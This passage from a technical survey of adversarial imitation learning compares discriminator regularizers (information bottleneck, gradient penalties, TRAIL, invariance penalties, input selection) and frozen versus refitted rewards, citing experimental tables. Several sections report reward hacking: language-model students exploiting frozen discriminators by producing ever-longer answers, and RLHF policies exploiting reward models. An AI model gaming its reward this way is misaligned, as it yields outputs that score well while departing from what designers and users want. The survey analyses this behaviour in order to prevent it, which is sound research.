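In an independent test, the bottleneck ranked below the gradient penalty. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) used GAIL without access to the expert's actions as the baseline in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*. They tested it on 13 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and three runs per method. The table shows the scores on the three humanoid tasks and the average over all 13.

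| Task | No regularizer | Bottleneck | Gradient penalty | Both | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 5 | 258 | 856 | 864 | 906 |
| Humanoid, walk | 1 | 658 | 798 | 796 | 810 |
| Humanoid, run | 1 | 677 | 683 | 692 | 737 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 610 | 776 | 864 | 880 | 914 |

Without a regularizer, the humanoid learned nothing. With the bottleneck it learned to walk and run but not to stand, and with the gradient penalty it learned all three. Using both was only slightly better than using the penalty alone. The difference from Peng and colleagues' results may be due to the data, since a single clip is much easier to memorize than a million steps. Jaegle and colleagues also tuned their gradient penalty, which may have improved its results.

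VAIL can still perform poorly with a very small dataset, despite its bottleneck. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained VAIL on six Atari games, using demonstrations that covered only the first tenth of the play before the expert lost a life. Over ten runs per game, VAIL averaged 0.37 times the expert's score and beat the expert in one game. Their own method, which adds two exploration rewards to VAIL's reward, averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. It still averaged 4.71 times without VAIL's reward, so exploration accounts for most of the gain. They did not test plain GAIL on these games, so the results do not show whether the bottleneck helped.

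Their loss, as written, also differs from the original by applying the KL limit only to the policy's data. In the one-dimensional example, the encoder could then leave the policy's codes at 0, place the expert's at +10 and separate the two almost perfectly without exceeding any budget. Anyone implementing the bottleneck should therefore check that the KL average covers both datasets.

The bottleneck remains an option in software but has not become the default. Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training game characters, has a switch for it, which is off in the example settings for a crawling creature. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues), a benchmark for humanoid and four-legged robots that was updated in November 2026, lists plain GAIL among its algorithms but not VAIL.

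For most designers, the penalty is the better first choice because it is simpler and did better in the independent comparison. The bottleneck is worth adding when the inputs are images or the demonstrations consist of a single clip. Peng and colleagues warn against combining the bottleneck with spectral normalization, because training tended to diverge when they did this in image generation.

### Training a new policy in a mirrored maze

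In all the results so far, the policy trained alongside its discriminator, which could correct its own mistakes in each round. Peng and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they learned a reward in one maze, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch in the maze's mirror image. The new policy had to turn left where the expert had turned right.

For this they applied the bottleneck to AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues for extracting a reusable reward, and called the result VAIRL. AIRL's learned function has the form

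f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The term g is the reward to be reused. The h terms largely cancel over an episode, so they can absorb effects that belong to the original maze. VAIRL puts a noisy encoder in front of both g and h.

The two mazes were a C-maze with one internal wall and an S-maze with two. The table gives the new policy's average return under the true reward, with the standard deviation over five runs.

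| Source of the frozen reward | S-maze | C-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (for comparison) | 153.2 | −5.1 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | 156.5 ± 5.6 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
| VAIRL | 74.0 ± 38.7 | −10.0 ± 2.2 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 | 62.3 ± 33.2 | −25.5 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −0.1 ± 0.3 | −9.1 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −15.3 ± 7.8 |
| VAIL | 20.8 ± 39.7 | −65.6 ± 18.9 |
| GAIL | 1.0 ± 1.3 | −24.6 ± 7.2 |

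In the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the penalty and the bottleneck together. In the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty. VAIRL alone reached about half the expert's return, with large differences between runs. Only VAIRL with the penalty matched the expert reliably.

The row with β = 0 keeps the noisy code but removes the limit on information. Removing the limit clearly hurt performance in the C-maze. In the S-maze, the difference between 62 and 74 is well within the variation between runs. The S-maze results therefore show that the noisy encoder helps, but they are weak evidence that the budget does. Peng and colleagues also used a different budget for each maze, 0.5 for the C-maze and 0.05 for the S-maze. A designer without access to the true reward would find it hard to choose between these values.

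The bottleneck did not make GAIL's reward reusable. In the C-maze, VAIL's frozen reward did much worse than GAIL's. In the S-maze, its average was higher than GAIL's, but with a standard deviation of 40. Reuse fails because GAIL's reward compares the expert with a particular policy, and the new policy visits other places. A smoother reward may make this worse by pulling the new policy steadily towards the side where the opening used to be. VAIL's success at copying movements therefore does not show that its discriminator is safe to freeze.

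Another variant of AIRL, presented in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), learns a transferable reward without this kind of bottleneck. Policies trained on its rewards came close to the expert's score in all five trials, both in a maze with a moved wall and on a four-legged robot with its front legs disabled.

The maze results show that a reward can remain useful through one new round of training, but in a setting that left little room for exploitable errors. The reward depended on a two-coordinate position, and there were more than 500 demonstration trajectories. A humanoid has dozens of joints, which give a policy many more ways to score well while moving badly.

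### What the policy can still exploit

The budget applies only to the average over the training data. Behaviour outside those data does not affect the average, so the encoder can map it to a code of +10. In the one-dimensional example, that code has a logit of 20. GAIL's formula then gives a reward of 20, compared with 2.1 for the expert, and a frozen discriminator would keep giving it.

Similar exploitation occurs in language models, which developers often train on the scores of a reward model, a network that has learned from human rankings of answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put an information bottleneck into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from 2026, uses the same KL bound with the same Gaussian prior. Miao and colleagues found that answers that exploited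 the reward model had codes far from those of ordinary answers. They added a second penalty on these outlying codes during the language model's training, which improved the results further. The bottleneck alone therefore did not remove exploitation, but it made some of it easier to detect.

A designer of an imitation system could monitor the policy's codes in the same way, but this would not catch every blind spot. If the encoder has discarded the information that distinguishes a bad movement from a good one, both movements produce the same normal-looking code.

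*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which introduced the technique that the VDB adapts, reported that its image classifier resisted 13 of 30 deliberate attacks, while ordinary classifiers resisted none. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested such classifiers with stronger attacks. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell to zero when the attack restarted from enough random points. They concluded that the bottleneck mainly made the classifier's gradients less useful for finding mistakes and left most of the mistakes in place.

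Uninformative gradients do little to protect the discriminator in imitation learning, because the policy searches by trial and error. However, the policy is more restricted than an attacker, since it can only produce inputs the simulated body can reach.

Korshunova and colleagues also built a small problem in which the ideal bottleneck would keep only one reliable feature. The first input ranged from −10 to 10, and its sign always gave the right label. The second ranged from −1 to 1, and its sign gave the right label 90% of the time. The trained classifier used both, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the second input by 1. A bottleneck therefore doesn't guarantee that the discriminator relies only on the features that matter.

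### What a tight budget leaves out

Limiting information favours common differences over important ones. Suppose a robot always leans slightly more than the expert and also slips in 1% of its steps, while the expert never slips. The encoder uses 0.5 nats to encode the lean, as in the one-dimensional example. At that point, a little more information about the lean still lowers the average classification loss by about 0.45 nats per nat of information. Information about the slips can lower it by at most 0.13 nats per nat, because slips are so rare. The loss is therefore lowest when the encoder encodes the lean and ignores the slips, so a step with a slip receives about the same reward as any other.

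If the policy learns to stand straighter, the lean takes up less of the information budget, β falls, and the slips become worth encoding. If the robot's body differs from the expert's, the lean may never disappear, and the slips can stay hidden from the discriminator throughout training. Irrelevant differences can also use up the budget. When Jaegle and colleagues added meaningless inputs that differed between expert and policy, the version with the bottleneck was still sensitive to them.

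*DecompGAIL* (2025), a study of simulated traffic, found a similar drawback with gradient penalties. It splits the discriminator so that it ignores irrelevant interactions between other vehicles. Gradient penalties slightly improved a simpler discriminator without this split. Adding them to the split discriminator made the vehicles' speeds and accelerations slightly more realistic but reduced overall realism. The researchers attribute this reduction to the discriminator becoming worse at detecting events that determine how realistically vehicles interact with each other and with the road. A designer who further limits the discriminator's information should therefore have it score some recordings of rare, serious mistakes before and after the change, because these mistakes barely affect its average accuracy.

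## Keeping the discriminator off irrelevant features

Even with limited flexibility or information, a discriminator can still use spurious features. These features separate the expert's data from the policy's but have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of a robot's gripper or the position of an object the robot never needs to touch. Using them lowers the discriminator's loss just as using relevant features does.

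### Why a better policy can get a worse reward

Suppose a robot has to lift a cube and receives one reward per episode, −ln(1 − D). The expert succeeds in 99% of episodes. The background in the policy's videos appears a thousand times less often in the expert's videos, and the policy cannot change it. If the background is unrelated to success, the best discriminator multiplies the density ratio for success or failure by the density ratio for the background. The table shows the rewards with and without the background as an input.

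| Policy's success rate | Success, background hidden | Failure, background hidden | Success, background visible | Failure, background visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

With the background hidden, a success still earns 0.65 more reward than a failure when the policy succeeds 90% of the time. With the background visible, the difference shrinks from 0.09 to 0.001 as the policy improves, because success becomes weaker evidence that the behavior came from the expert while the background remains equally strong evidence.

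The logit reward would avoid this in theory. The background subtracts 6.9 from the logit of every episode, so the gap between successful and failed episodes is the same as when the background is hidden. But a real network may never learn that gap accurately, because the background alone brings its loss close to zero.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* tested whether training the discriminator on the policy's successful episodes makes the reward worse. The researchers used the true task reward to remove those episodes from the discriminator's training data and changed nothing else. In a grid world where the agent had to go to a named object, this raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% with the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000.

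### Two blocks that the robot could ignore

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robot arms that learn from camera images. In their main example, an arm in a 35 × 35 cm workspace must lift a red cube. People recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. The discriminator received single frames without actions, and the policy's reward was −ln(1 − D). For evaluation only, the researchers counted one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

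GAIL with early stopping, a rule that cuts some of the policy's episodes short, scored about 165. When the researchers added a blue and a green block, its score fell to about 30. Their own method, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), scored about 155 without the extra blocks and about 180 with them. Each score is the best from the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs.

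Żołna and colleagues concluded that GAIL's discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in each demonstration. They recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified new recordings of the expert as the policy's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups about the same throughout training.

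In a control experiment, the policy's training episodes started with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer distinguish the expert by the layout. GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though evaluation still used new positions.

The researchers also simulated perfect memorization with an "oracle" discriminator that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame 0. On plain lifting, policies trained on this reward reached about half of TRAIL's score. With the extra blocks, they scored below 5. The policies probably learned something on the plain task because the researchers had also added the demonstrations to the memory of past steps that the policy and critic learn from. The critic could learn from the demonstrations that states along the expert's path are valuable, even though the policy's own actions earned no reward.

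A spurious feature can also differ consistently between the expert's data and the policy's. In another test, the expert's gripper had a different shade from the policy's, as might happen when a real robot wears after the demonstrations are recorded. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators. Held-out demonstrations would not reveal this problem, because they also show the expert's gripper and the discriminator would score them as expert. They reveal only features that the discriminator has memorized from particular recordings.

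### Training the discriminator to forget

TRAIL gives the discriminator two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of policy frames, chosen so that only spurious features distinguish them. Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 frames of each episode, which cover half a second to a second, before much task behaviour has happened. They also tried frames from a random policy run in both the expert's setting and the policy's. Both versions worked about equally well on a lifting task with extra blocks and a differently coloured robot. Early frames are more practical because they need no new data or access to the expert's setup.

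Write G for the usual quantity that the discriminator maximizes, the sum of ln D over expert frames and ln(1 − D) over policy frames. TRAIL's discriminator maximizes

G(ordinary frames) − G(constraining frames)

but drops the second term whenever it classifies fewer than half of the constraining frames correctly. While the term is active, training reverses the usual lesson on these frames by lowering D for the expert's and raising it for the policy's. Without the cut-off, the discriminator could increase its objective without limit by labelling every constraining frame backwards with total confidence. With it, accuracy on these frames should stay near 50%, which is guessing.

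Irrelevant blocks usually stay where they are, so a discriminator that ignores their layout in the first second is less likely to use it later. It can still learn to recognize a lifted cube, because the cube has not yet been lifted in the early frames. Using between 1 and 20 early frames worked well on two tasks, but performance declined gradually beyond 20, probably because the later frames contain some task behaviour, which the discriminator must also ignore.

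The constraint cannot remove a spurious feature that appears only later in the episode. For example, if human demonstrators hesitate just before closing the gripper, the early frames do not show the hesitation. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not allow suitable constraining sets, but they expect sets that cover only some of the irrelevant features to still help.

Early stopping reduces the number of successful policy frames that the discriminator must label as non-expert. The adaptive version restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median so far for 10 steps in a row. The discriminator then sees the completed task mainly in expert data, so it can keep treating completion as a sign of the expert. GAIL with this rule reached human performance on lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. Stopping after a fixed number of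 steps also worked when well tuned, but the best number differed between tasks. The software should treat these stops as time limits rather than terminal states.

Early stopping was not enough on harder tasks. GAIL with early stopping failed completely at inserting a block. TRAIL, which differs only in its constraining sets, reached human level on that task and on three other tasks that had no deliberately added spurious features.

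### Would ordinary regularization have been enough?

Żołna and colleagues argue that generic regularization cannot solve the problem. The discriminator must be able to detect where the red cube is, so it can also detect where the other blocks are. A penalty on the discriminator's slope treats them alike, because moving a blue block or the red cube by a centimetre changes about the same number of pixels. If the spurious feature is easier to detect, strong regularization may even make the discriminator rely on it more.

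A rough calculation supports this argument. If two irrelevant blocks can start anywhere in the workspace, a new layout typically differs from the nearest of 100 recorded ones by about 7 cm, combining the distances between the old and new positions of both blocks. A discriminator can therefore recognize the recorded layouts without being very precise. Smoothing the discriminator enough to ignore 7 cm differences would also hide whether the arm had lifted the cube by a few centimetres. Adding demonstrations reduces the difference only slowly, since even 10,000 would leave it at about 2 cm.

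The experimental evidence is weaker. The researchers report that spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can magnify differences between its inputs, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. They give no scores for this run and tested no other standard regularizer at different strengths. They trained the discriminator at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the same as the policy's. In Orsini and colleagues' control tasks, an unregularized discriminator worked best at 10⁻⁶. A lower rate might have slowed the memorization, though the best rate for camera images could differ.

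TRAIL also depends on generic regularization. All the main experiments used data augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the discriminator's images, crops and rotates them, and adds noise. The table shows the approximate scores with and without augmentation.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
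| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL's score fell from 180 to 10 when the researchers removed augmentation. One possible reason is that 100 demonstrations provide only 1,000 early frames. A flexible network could memorize these frames as exceptions, classify them at chance as the constraint requires, and still recognize the recorded layouts in all other frames. Augmentation makes this harder because the network never receives exactly the same image twice.

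Another generic restriction is to replace the discriminator's image-processing layers with a fixed network of random weights and train only a tiny classifier on its output. With early stopping, this was the only GAIL variant that did better than behavioural cloning on lifting with extra blocks. TRAIL still scored clearly higher, and the version with random features eventually overfitted. Random features make precise layouts harder for the discriminator to detect, but they can also discard details that the task needs, and the designer can't control which details are lost.

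The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. Generic regularization was not enough in their hardest lifting tests, but the constraining sets also did not work without it.

### Penalizing features that are unreliable across settings

TRAIL requires the designer to know where in the data the irrelevant differences appear on their own. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, instead try to find features whose usefulness changes between settings, for instance between different experts or between older and newer versions of the policy. They borrow a penalty from invariant risk minimization, a method for supervised learning. It multiplies the discriminator's logit by a factor w, which stays at 1, and adds to the loss in each setting

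λ · (derivative of the loss with respect to w)²

The derivative is zero when the discriminator could not reduce its loss in that setting by becoming more confident or less confident overall.

Suppose the background identifies the expert correctly 90% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. A discriminator trained on equal amounts of both gives the background a logit of ±1.10, which matches the average accuracy of 75%. The derivative is then 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.165 in the first setting and +0.165 in the second. With λ = 50, the value used in the robot experiments, the penalty averages 1.36, about twice the loss from pure guessing. Ignoring the background therefore gives a lower total loss. A feature that is correct 75% of the time in both settings incurs no penalty at the same logit.

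In this example, if the software pools data from the different settings before computing the derivative, −0.165 and +0.165 cancel and the penalty disappears. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that the method does not need explicitly specified settings, but a designer who wants it to detect this kind of feature should keep the settings separate.

The penalty can also limit the discriminator's reliance on useful features. Suppose a feature separates expert and policy perfectly in every setting, and the discriminator starts at D = 0.5. With λ = 50, gradual training gets stuck at a logit of about ±0.02, because any further step would increase the penalty more than it reduces the classification loss. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from making the discriminator less confident in general. A control with randomly shuffled settings could separate this effect from that of discouraging irrelevant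 features, but the experiments do not include one.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann compared their penalty with a gradient penalty on four simulated robots, using ten expert trajectories. They trained the policies with SAC, which reuses old data, and with PPO, which does not. The table gives the average true return for GAIL.

| Robot and algorithm | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
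|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SAC | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 | 4,304 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 | 9,019 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 | 3,985 |
| Ant, PPO | 18 | −28 | 26 | 4,304 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 2,577 | 4,118 | 2,788 | 9,019 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,860 | 2,709 | 3,174 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 2,649 | 1,946 | 3,444 | 3,985 |

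With GAIL, the invariance penalty did better than the gradient penalty in every combination of task and algorithm except HalfCheetah with PPO, but the standard deviations are mostly around 1,000, so many of the differences are uncertain. With AIRL, it had the highest average return in all eight combinations. On Ant with PPO, no version learned the task. On Hopper, every version scored far above the expert, so a higher return there does not show better imitation.

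The gradient penalty may also have been too strong. The researchers tested it only at λ = 50, but Orsini and colleagues found λ = 1 best overall. The two groups' implementations may differ. Still, a fair comparison would have tuned both penalties.

A smaller navigation task shows how difficult the penalty can be to tune. The experts travelled to a target through different intermediate goals, which created separate settings by design. With one discriminator update per round, GAIL did best with λ = 10. With two updates, it did best with no penalty, scoring −22,320 against −27,169 for the best penalized version. The best λ was 0.01 with five updates and 1 with ten. A designer who cannot measure the true return would have no obvious way to choose λ.

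*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the same principle to a different goal, recovering rewards that remain usable when the environment changes.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The most direct way to prevent the discriminator from using a feature is to remove it from the input. An ideal discriminator then gives two policies the same reward if the remaining inputs have the same distribution under both, no matter how much the policies differ in other ways.

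Actions can be left out of the discriminator's input. Orsini and colleagues found that including them usually helped when the demonstrations came from trained agents, although discriminators given only states did almost as well. With human demonstrations, leaving actions out worked better. The researchers suspect this is because the policy's episodes have a fixed length, which forces it to move at a different speed from the people. The discriminator can then use the actions to distinguish the policy from the people, even when the policy's movements are right.

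For video, Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove most of the visual appearance before passing the images to any network. Their software compares the logarithm of each pixel's brightness in two successive frames and records +1 if it rises by at least a set threshold, −1 if it falls by at least that much, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the brightness of both frames adds the same constant to both logarithms, so the result does not change. The software also shifts one frame by a pixel so that the edges of motionless objects remain visible.

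They tested this on simulated robots whose surroundings or bodies looked different in the expert's videos. When everything differed, their method scored 898, close to the expert, while a method that learns to ignore appearance from randomly altered images scored 203. When only the background differed, the scores were 858 and 441. The method trained on altered images scored higher at opening a door under different lighting, 150 against 111. This kind of input would help with a recoloured gripper but probably not with memorized block positions, since the blocks' outlines still show them.

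*SeMAIL* (2023) learns the separation instead, using one model for the task-relevant part of the image and another for distractors. It did better than three other methods on almost all of the six visual control tasks tested. The designer doesn't have to specify the separation by hand, but the method may treat something important as a distractor.

Designers of humanoid controllers often choose the discriminator's inputs by hand. The discriminator in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* receives only 20 joint positions from each of several successive steps. *SkillX* (2026), which trains humanoids to play football, gives the discriminator 136 numbers per frame describing full-body motion. Its policy has separate inputs that also include external objects and the requested skill, so the policy can react to the ball without the discriminator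 receiving the ball's position.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Right in the Right Way* that a discriminator trained on a language model's raw text can rely on any statistical difference from human text, including length, word choice and formatting. In their bug-fixing experiment, the model writes out its reasoning before the corrected code, but the human demonstrations contain only code. The presence of reasoning would be enough to identify the model, so they remove it before giving the answer to the discriminator. For stories, they give the discriminator a compressed description instead of the full text. Even a short list of chosen features can contain a shortcut. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) found that answer length was a shortcut in a reward built on eight named features.

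Whatever the discriminator cannot see, the policy is free to get wrong. The table gives the likely cost of each choice.

| Choice | Spurious difference it removes | What the policy can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out actions | Speed and style of commands | Jerky or wasteful commands that lead to the right states |
| Brightness changes instead of images | Colour and lighting | Picking up an object of the wrong colour |
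| Joint positions only | Surroundings and objects | Slipping feet or a missed ball |
| Description instead of full story | Wording and formatting | Clumsy sentences |
| Constraining sets | Starting layout and appearance | Knocking over objects that the discriminator has learned to ignore |

Some of these drawbacks are acceptable. A robot that has to lift a red cube can safely push a blue block aside, but not a glass of water. Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited where appearance matters to the task. The harm can be large, as in *ADP*, where hiding foot contact from the discriminator left the humanoid far less able to survive a push.

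A separate reward can enforce a requirement that the discriminator misses. Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's output by 1 if the corrected program passes its tests and by 0 otherwise. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. With the discriminator's reward alone, the edits were also small but accuracy did not improve, even though the discriminator's input included the whole program. A discriminator therefore needs the relevant input, but it may still fail to learn what makes that input correct.

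## Freezing or refitting the discriminator

The designer can refit the discriminator throughout policy training or freeze it. A refitted discriminator trains on new policy samples in every round, as in GAIL. A frozen one trains once, against an early version of the policy, and then gives the same reward for the same behaviour until training ends. Freezing is simpler and takes less compute, but it leads the policy away from expert behaviour even when the discriminator has learned its data perfectly.

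### Why a frozen reward overshoots

The best discriminator's logit is ln(E / P), where E describes the expert and P describes the policy that supplied the negatives. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same holds, up to a constant for each prompt, for language models when the discriminator compares two answers to one prompt. Freezing the discriminator fixes P at the early policy, so the reward stays highest for whatever that policy did too rarely compared with the expert, even after the current policy has started doing it too often.

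Suppose the expert gives a worked example in 60% of answers and the early policy in 20%. The frozen logit is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, for an answer with an example and ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, for one without. The table shows the average logit the policy receives as it includes an example in more of its answers.

| Policy's answers with an example | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
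| 20% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.10 | −0.51 |

The average score is highest when the policy matches the expert if the discriminator is refitted, but with a frozen discriminator it keeps rising until every answer contains an example. Quantities such as length or speed are even riskier, because the policy can push them beyond anything in either dataset, where the frozen discriminator's score is pure extrapolation.

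According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), each generated sample should move only "slightly" in the direction that raises the discriminator's output. The discriminator thus gives a direction for the next update. If it is frozen, it keeps giving that direction after the policy has moved past the expert's behavior.

In theory, a penalty for leaving the early policy can prevent the overshoot. Language-model training usually subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the discriminator was fitted against that same policy, P₀, and the reward is its exact logit, the best policy is proportional to

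P₀ · (E / P₀)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is exactly the expert. With β = 0.1, the odds in a worked example are already 15 million to one. The two language-model experiments below used β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. These values aren't directly comparable, because the experiments' reinforcement learning algorithm also rescales the rewards. Still, neither penalty prevented overshooting.

The problem appeared earlier in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained a reward predictor on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. When the researchers collected all the choices at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

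### Distilling a language model

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Companies often sell access to a teacher's answers but not to its internal probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for this case. In GAD, the teacher is the expert and the student is the policy.

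GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score, s. For each prompt, it compares the teacher's answer with one of the student's and minimizes

−ln sigmoid(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer))

The student's reward is the score of its own answer. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

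Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers from GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Each student model, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, first trained on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data while the discriminator also trained. They then ran two adversarial passes and kept refitting the discriminator throughout.

To test freezing, the researchers gave a student the same first pass, then paused its training while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After around 300 steps, the student began to exploit the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set, and the software cut answers off at 1,536.

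Chi and colleagues report that training with refitting was stable over thousands of steps and showed no sign of exploitation. This is good evidence that refitting prevented the runaway growth, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The frozen discriminator had also trained for two passes against a fixed student, which gave it more opportunity to overfit.

Students trained against a refitted discriminator still drifted towards longer answers. On the main test set, the five students' answers averaged 372 to 439 tokens, up from 322 to 345 before distillation. Students trained only to copy the teacher's answers averaged 318 to 329. Chi and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report partly for acceptable answer length, so the reported figures may understate the drift during training. The longer answers were not worse overall. Human judges preferred GAD's answers to those of the copying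 students in most comparisons, although the extra length may have influenced their choices.

Refitting also has drawbacks. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a simpler alternative, points out that GAD has to keep a second large model in memory and balance that model's progress against the student's. This balance affected Chi and colleagues' results. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 when its discriminator skipped the first pass, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying alone. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

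A refitted discriminator can also keep separating the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's in 89% of fresh comparisons on average, so the lack of obvious exploitation did not show that the student had matched the teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD gained less than competing methods on mathematics. It suggests this was because the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator easily told their answers apart and gave all the student's answers similar scores.

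### A reward with eight named features

GAD's discriminator is a large neural network, so it is hard to tell why it favoured long answers. Wiliński and colleagues used a discriminator small enough to read. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each answer by eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns
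- the proportions of five topics, estimated from the words in the answer
- length, in tokens divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression. Its logit is a weighted sum of the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, and the policy's reward is ln D.

The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, learned to answer both. It first learned to copy the demonstrations, then trained for 1,250 steps on the discriminators' rewards. The researchers compared frozen discriminators with ones refitted on recent answers, using the same features and starting policy in both cases.

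| Measure | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC on held-out prompts, end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win-rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The win-rates exclude ties and come from a language model that compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Before any adversarial training, the copying policy won 79.0% of these comparisons. Training against the frozen reward therefore undid much of what the policy had learned, while training against the refitted reward improved the policy further. In a direct comparison, the policy trained against the refitted reward beat the one trained against the frozen reward 84.2% of the time.

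An AUC of 0.076 means that the frozen discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer only 7.6% of the time. It usually rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own demonstrations. This reversal can serve as a warning sign.

The coefficients show how length could raise the score. For adult users, the length terms in the frozen logit are

2.57 · L + 2.75 · L²

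where L is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. The paper's appendix confirms that the coefficients apply to L itself, with no further rescaling. When an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, L rises from 0.28 to 0.72. The first term adds 1.14 and the second 1.22, so the logit rises by about 2.4 and the odds that the answer is the expert's grow more than tenfold. If D was 0.5 before, it is now about 0.91, and the reward rises from −0.69 to −0.09. A reward of ln D can never exceed zero, but this upper limit did not stop the exploitation.

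This calculation ignores the interactions between length and other features. For adults, the coefficient is −1.78 for length times helpfulness and +2.68 for length times harmlessness. If helpfulness and harmlessness are both scored 9 out of 10, these two terms add another 0.4 to the logit. The paper does not give the interactions with topics for this discriminator, so the full effect of length is uncertain.

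### Did the early policy lack length?

The policy's answers already averaged 574 tokens in the first 50 steps of the frozen run, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. The early answers were therefore not too short, contrary to what the overshooting argument suggests. In GAD too, students that had copied the teacher gave answers of almost exactly the teacher's length.

A likelier explanation is that copying had removed most of the real differences. At the start of PARED's refitted run, the AUC was 0.522, so the discriminator could barely distinguish the policy from the expert. Logistic regression still assigns coefficients, and they may reflect small differences in the spread of lengths or in how length combines with topic. These differences hardly matter near 550 tokens, but the squared term magnifies them as answers get longer.

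A second pair of runs fits this explanation. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original model without the copying stage, the AUC began at 0.831, so the discriminator had substantial differences to learn. The frozen reward then caused no large growth in length. The policy trained on the frozen reward won 67.0% of comparisons with the original model, and the policy trained on the refitted reward won 72.1%. A direct comparison between the two was inconclusive. With one run per condition, this evidence is only suggestive, but it gives designers reason to be especially wary of freezing a discriminator that was fitted against an already good imitator.

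### Removing the feature worked as well

The same study also contains evidence against the need for refitting. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment without length among the features.

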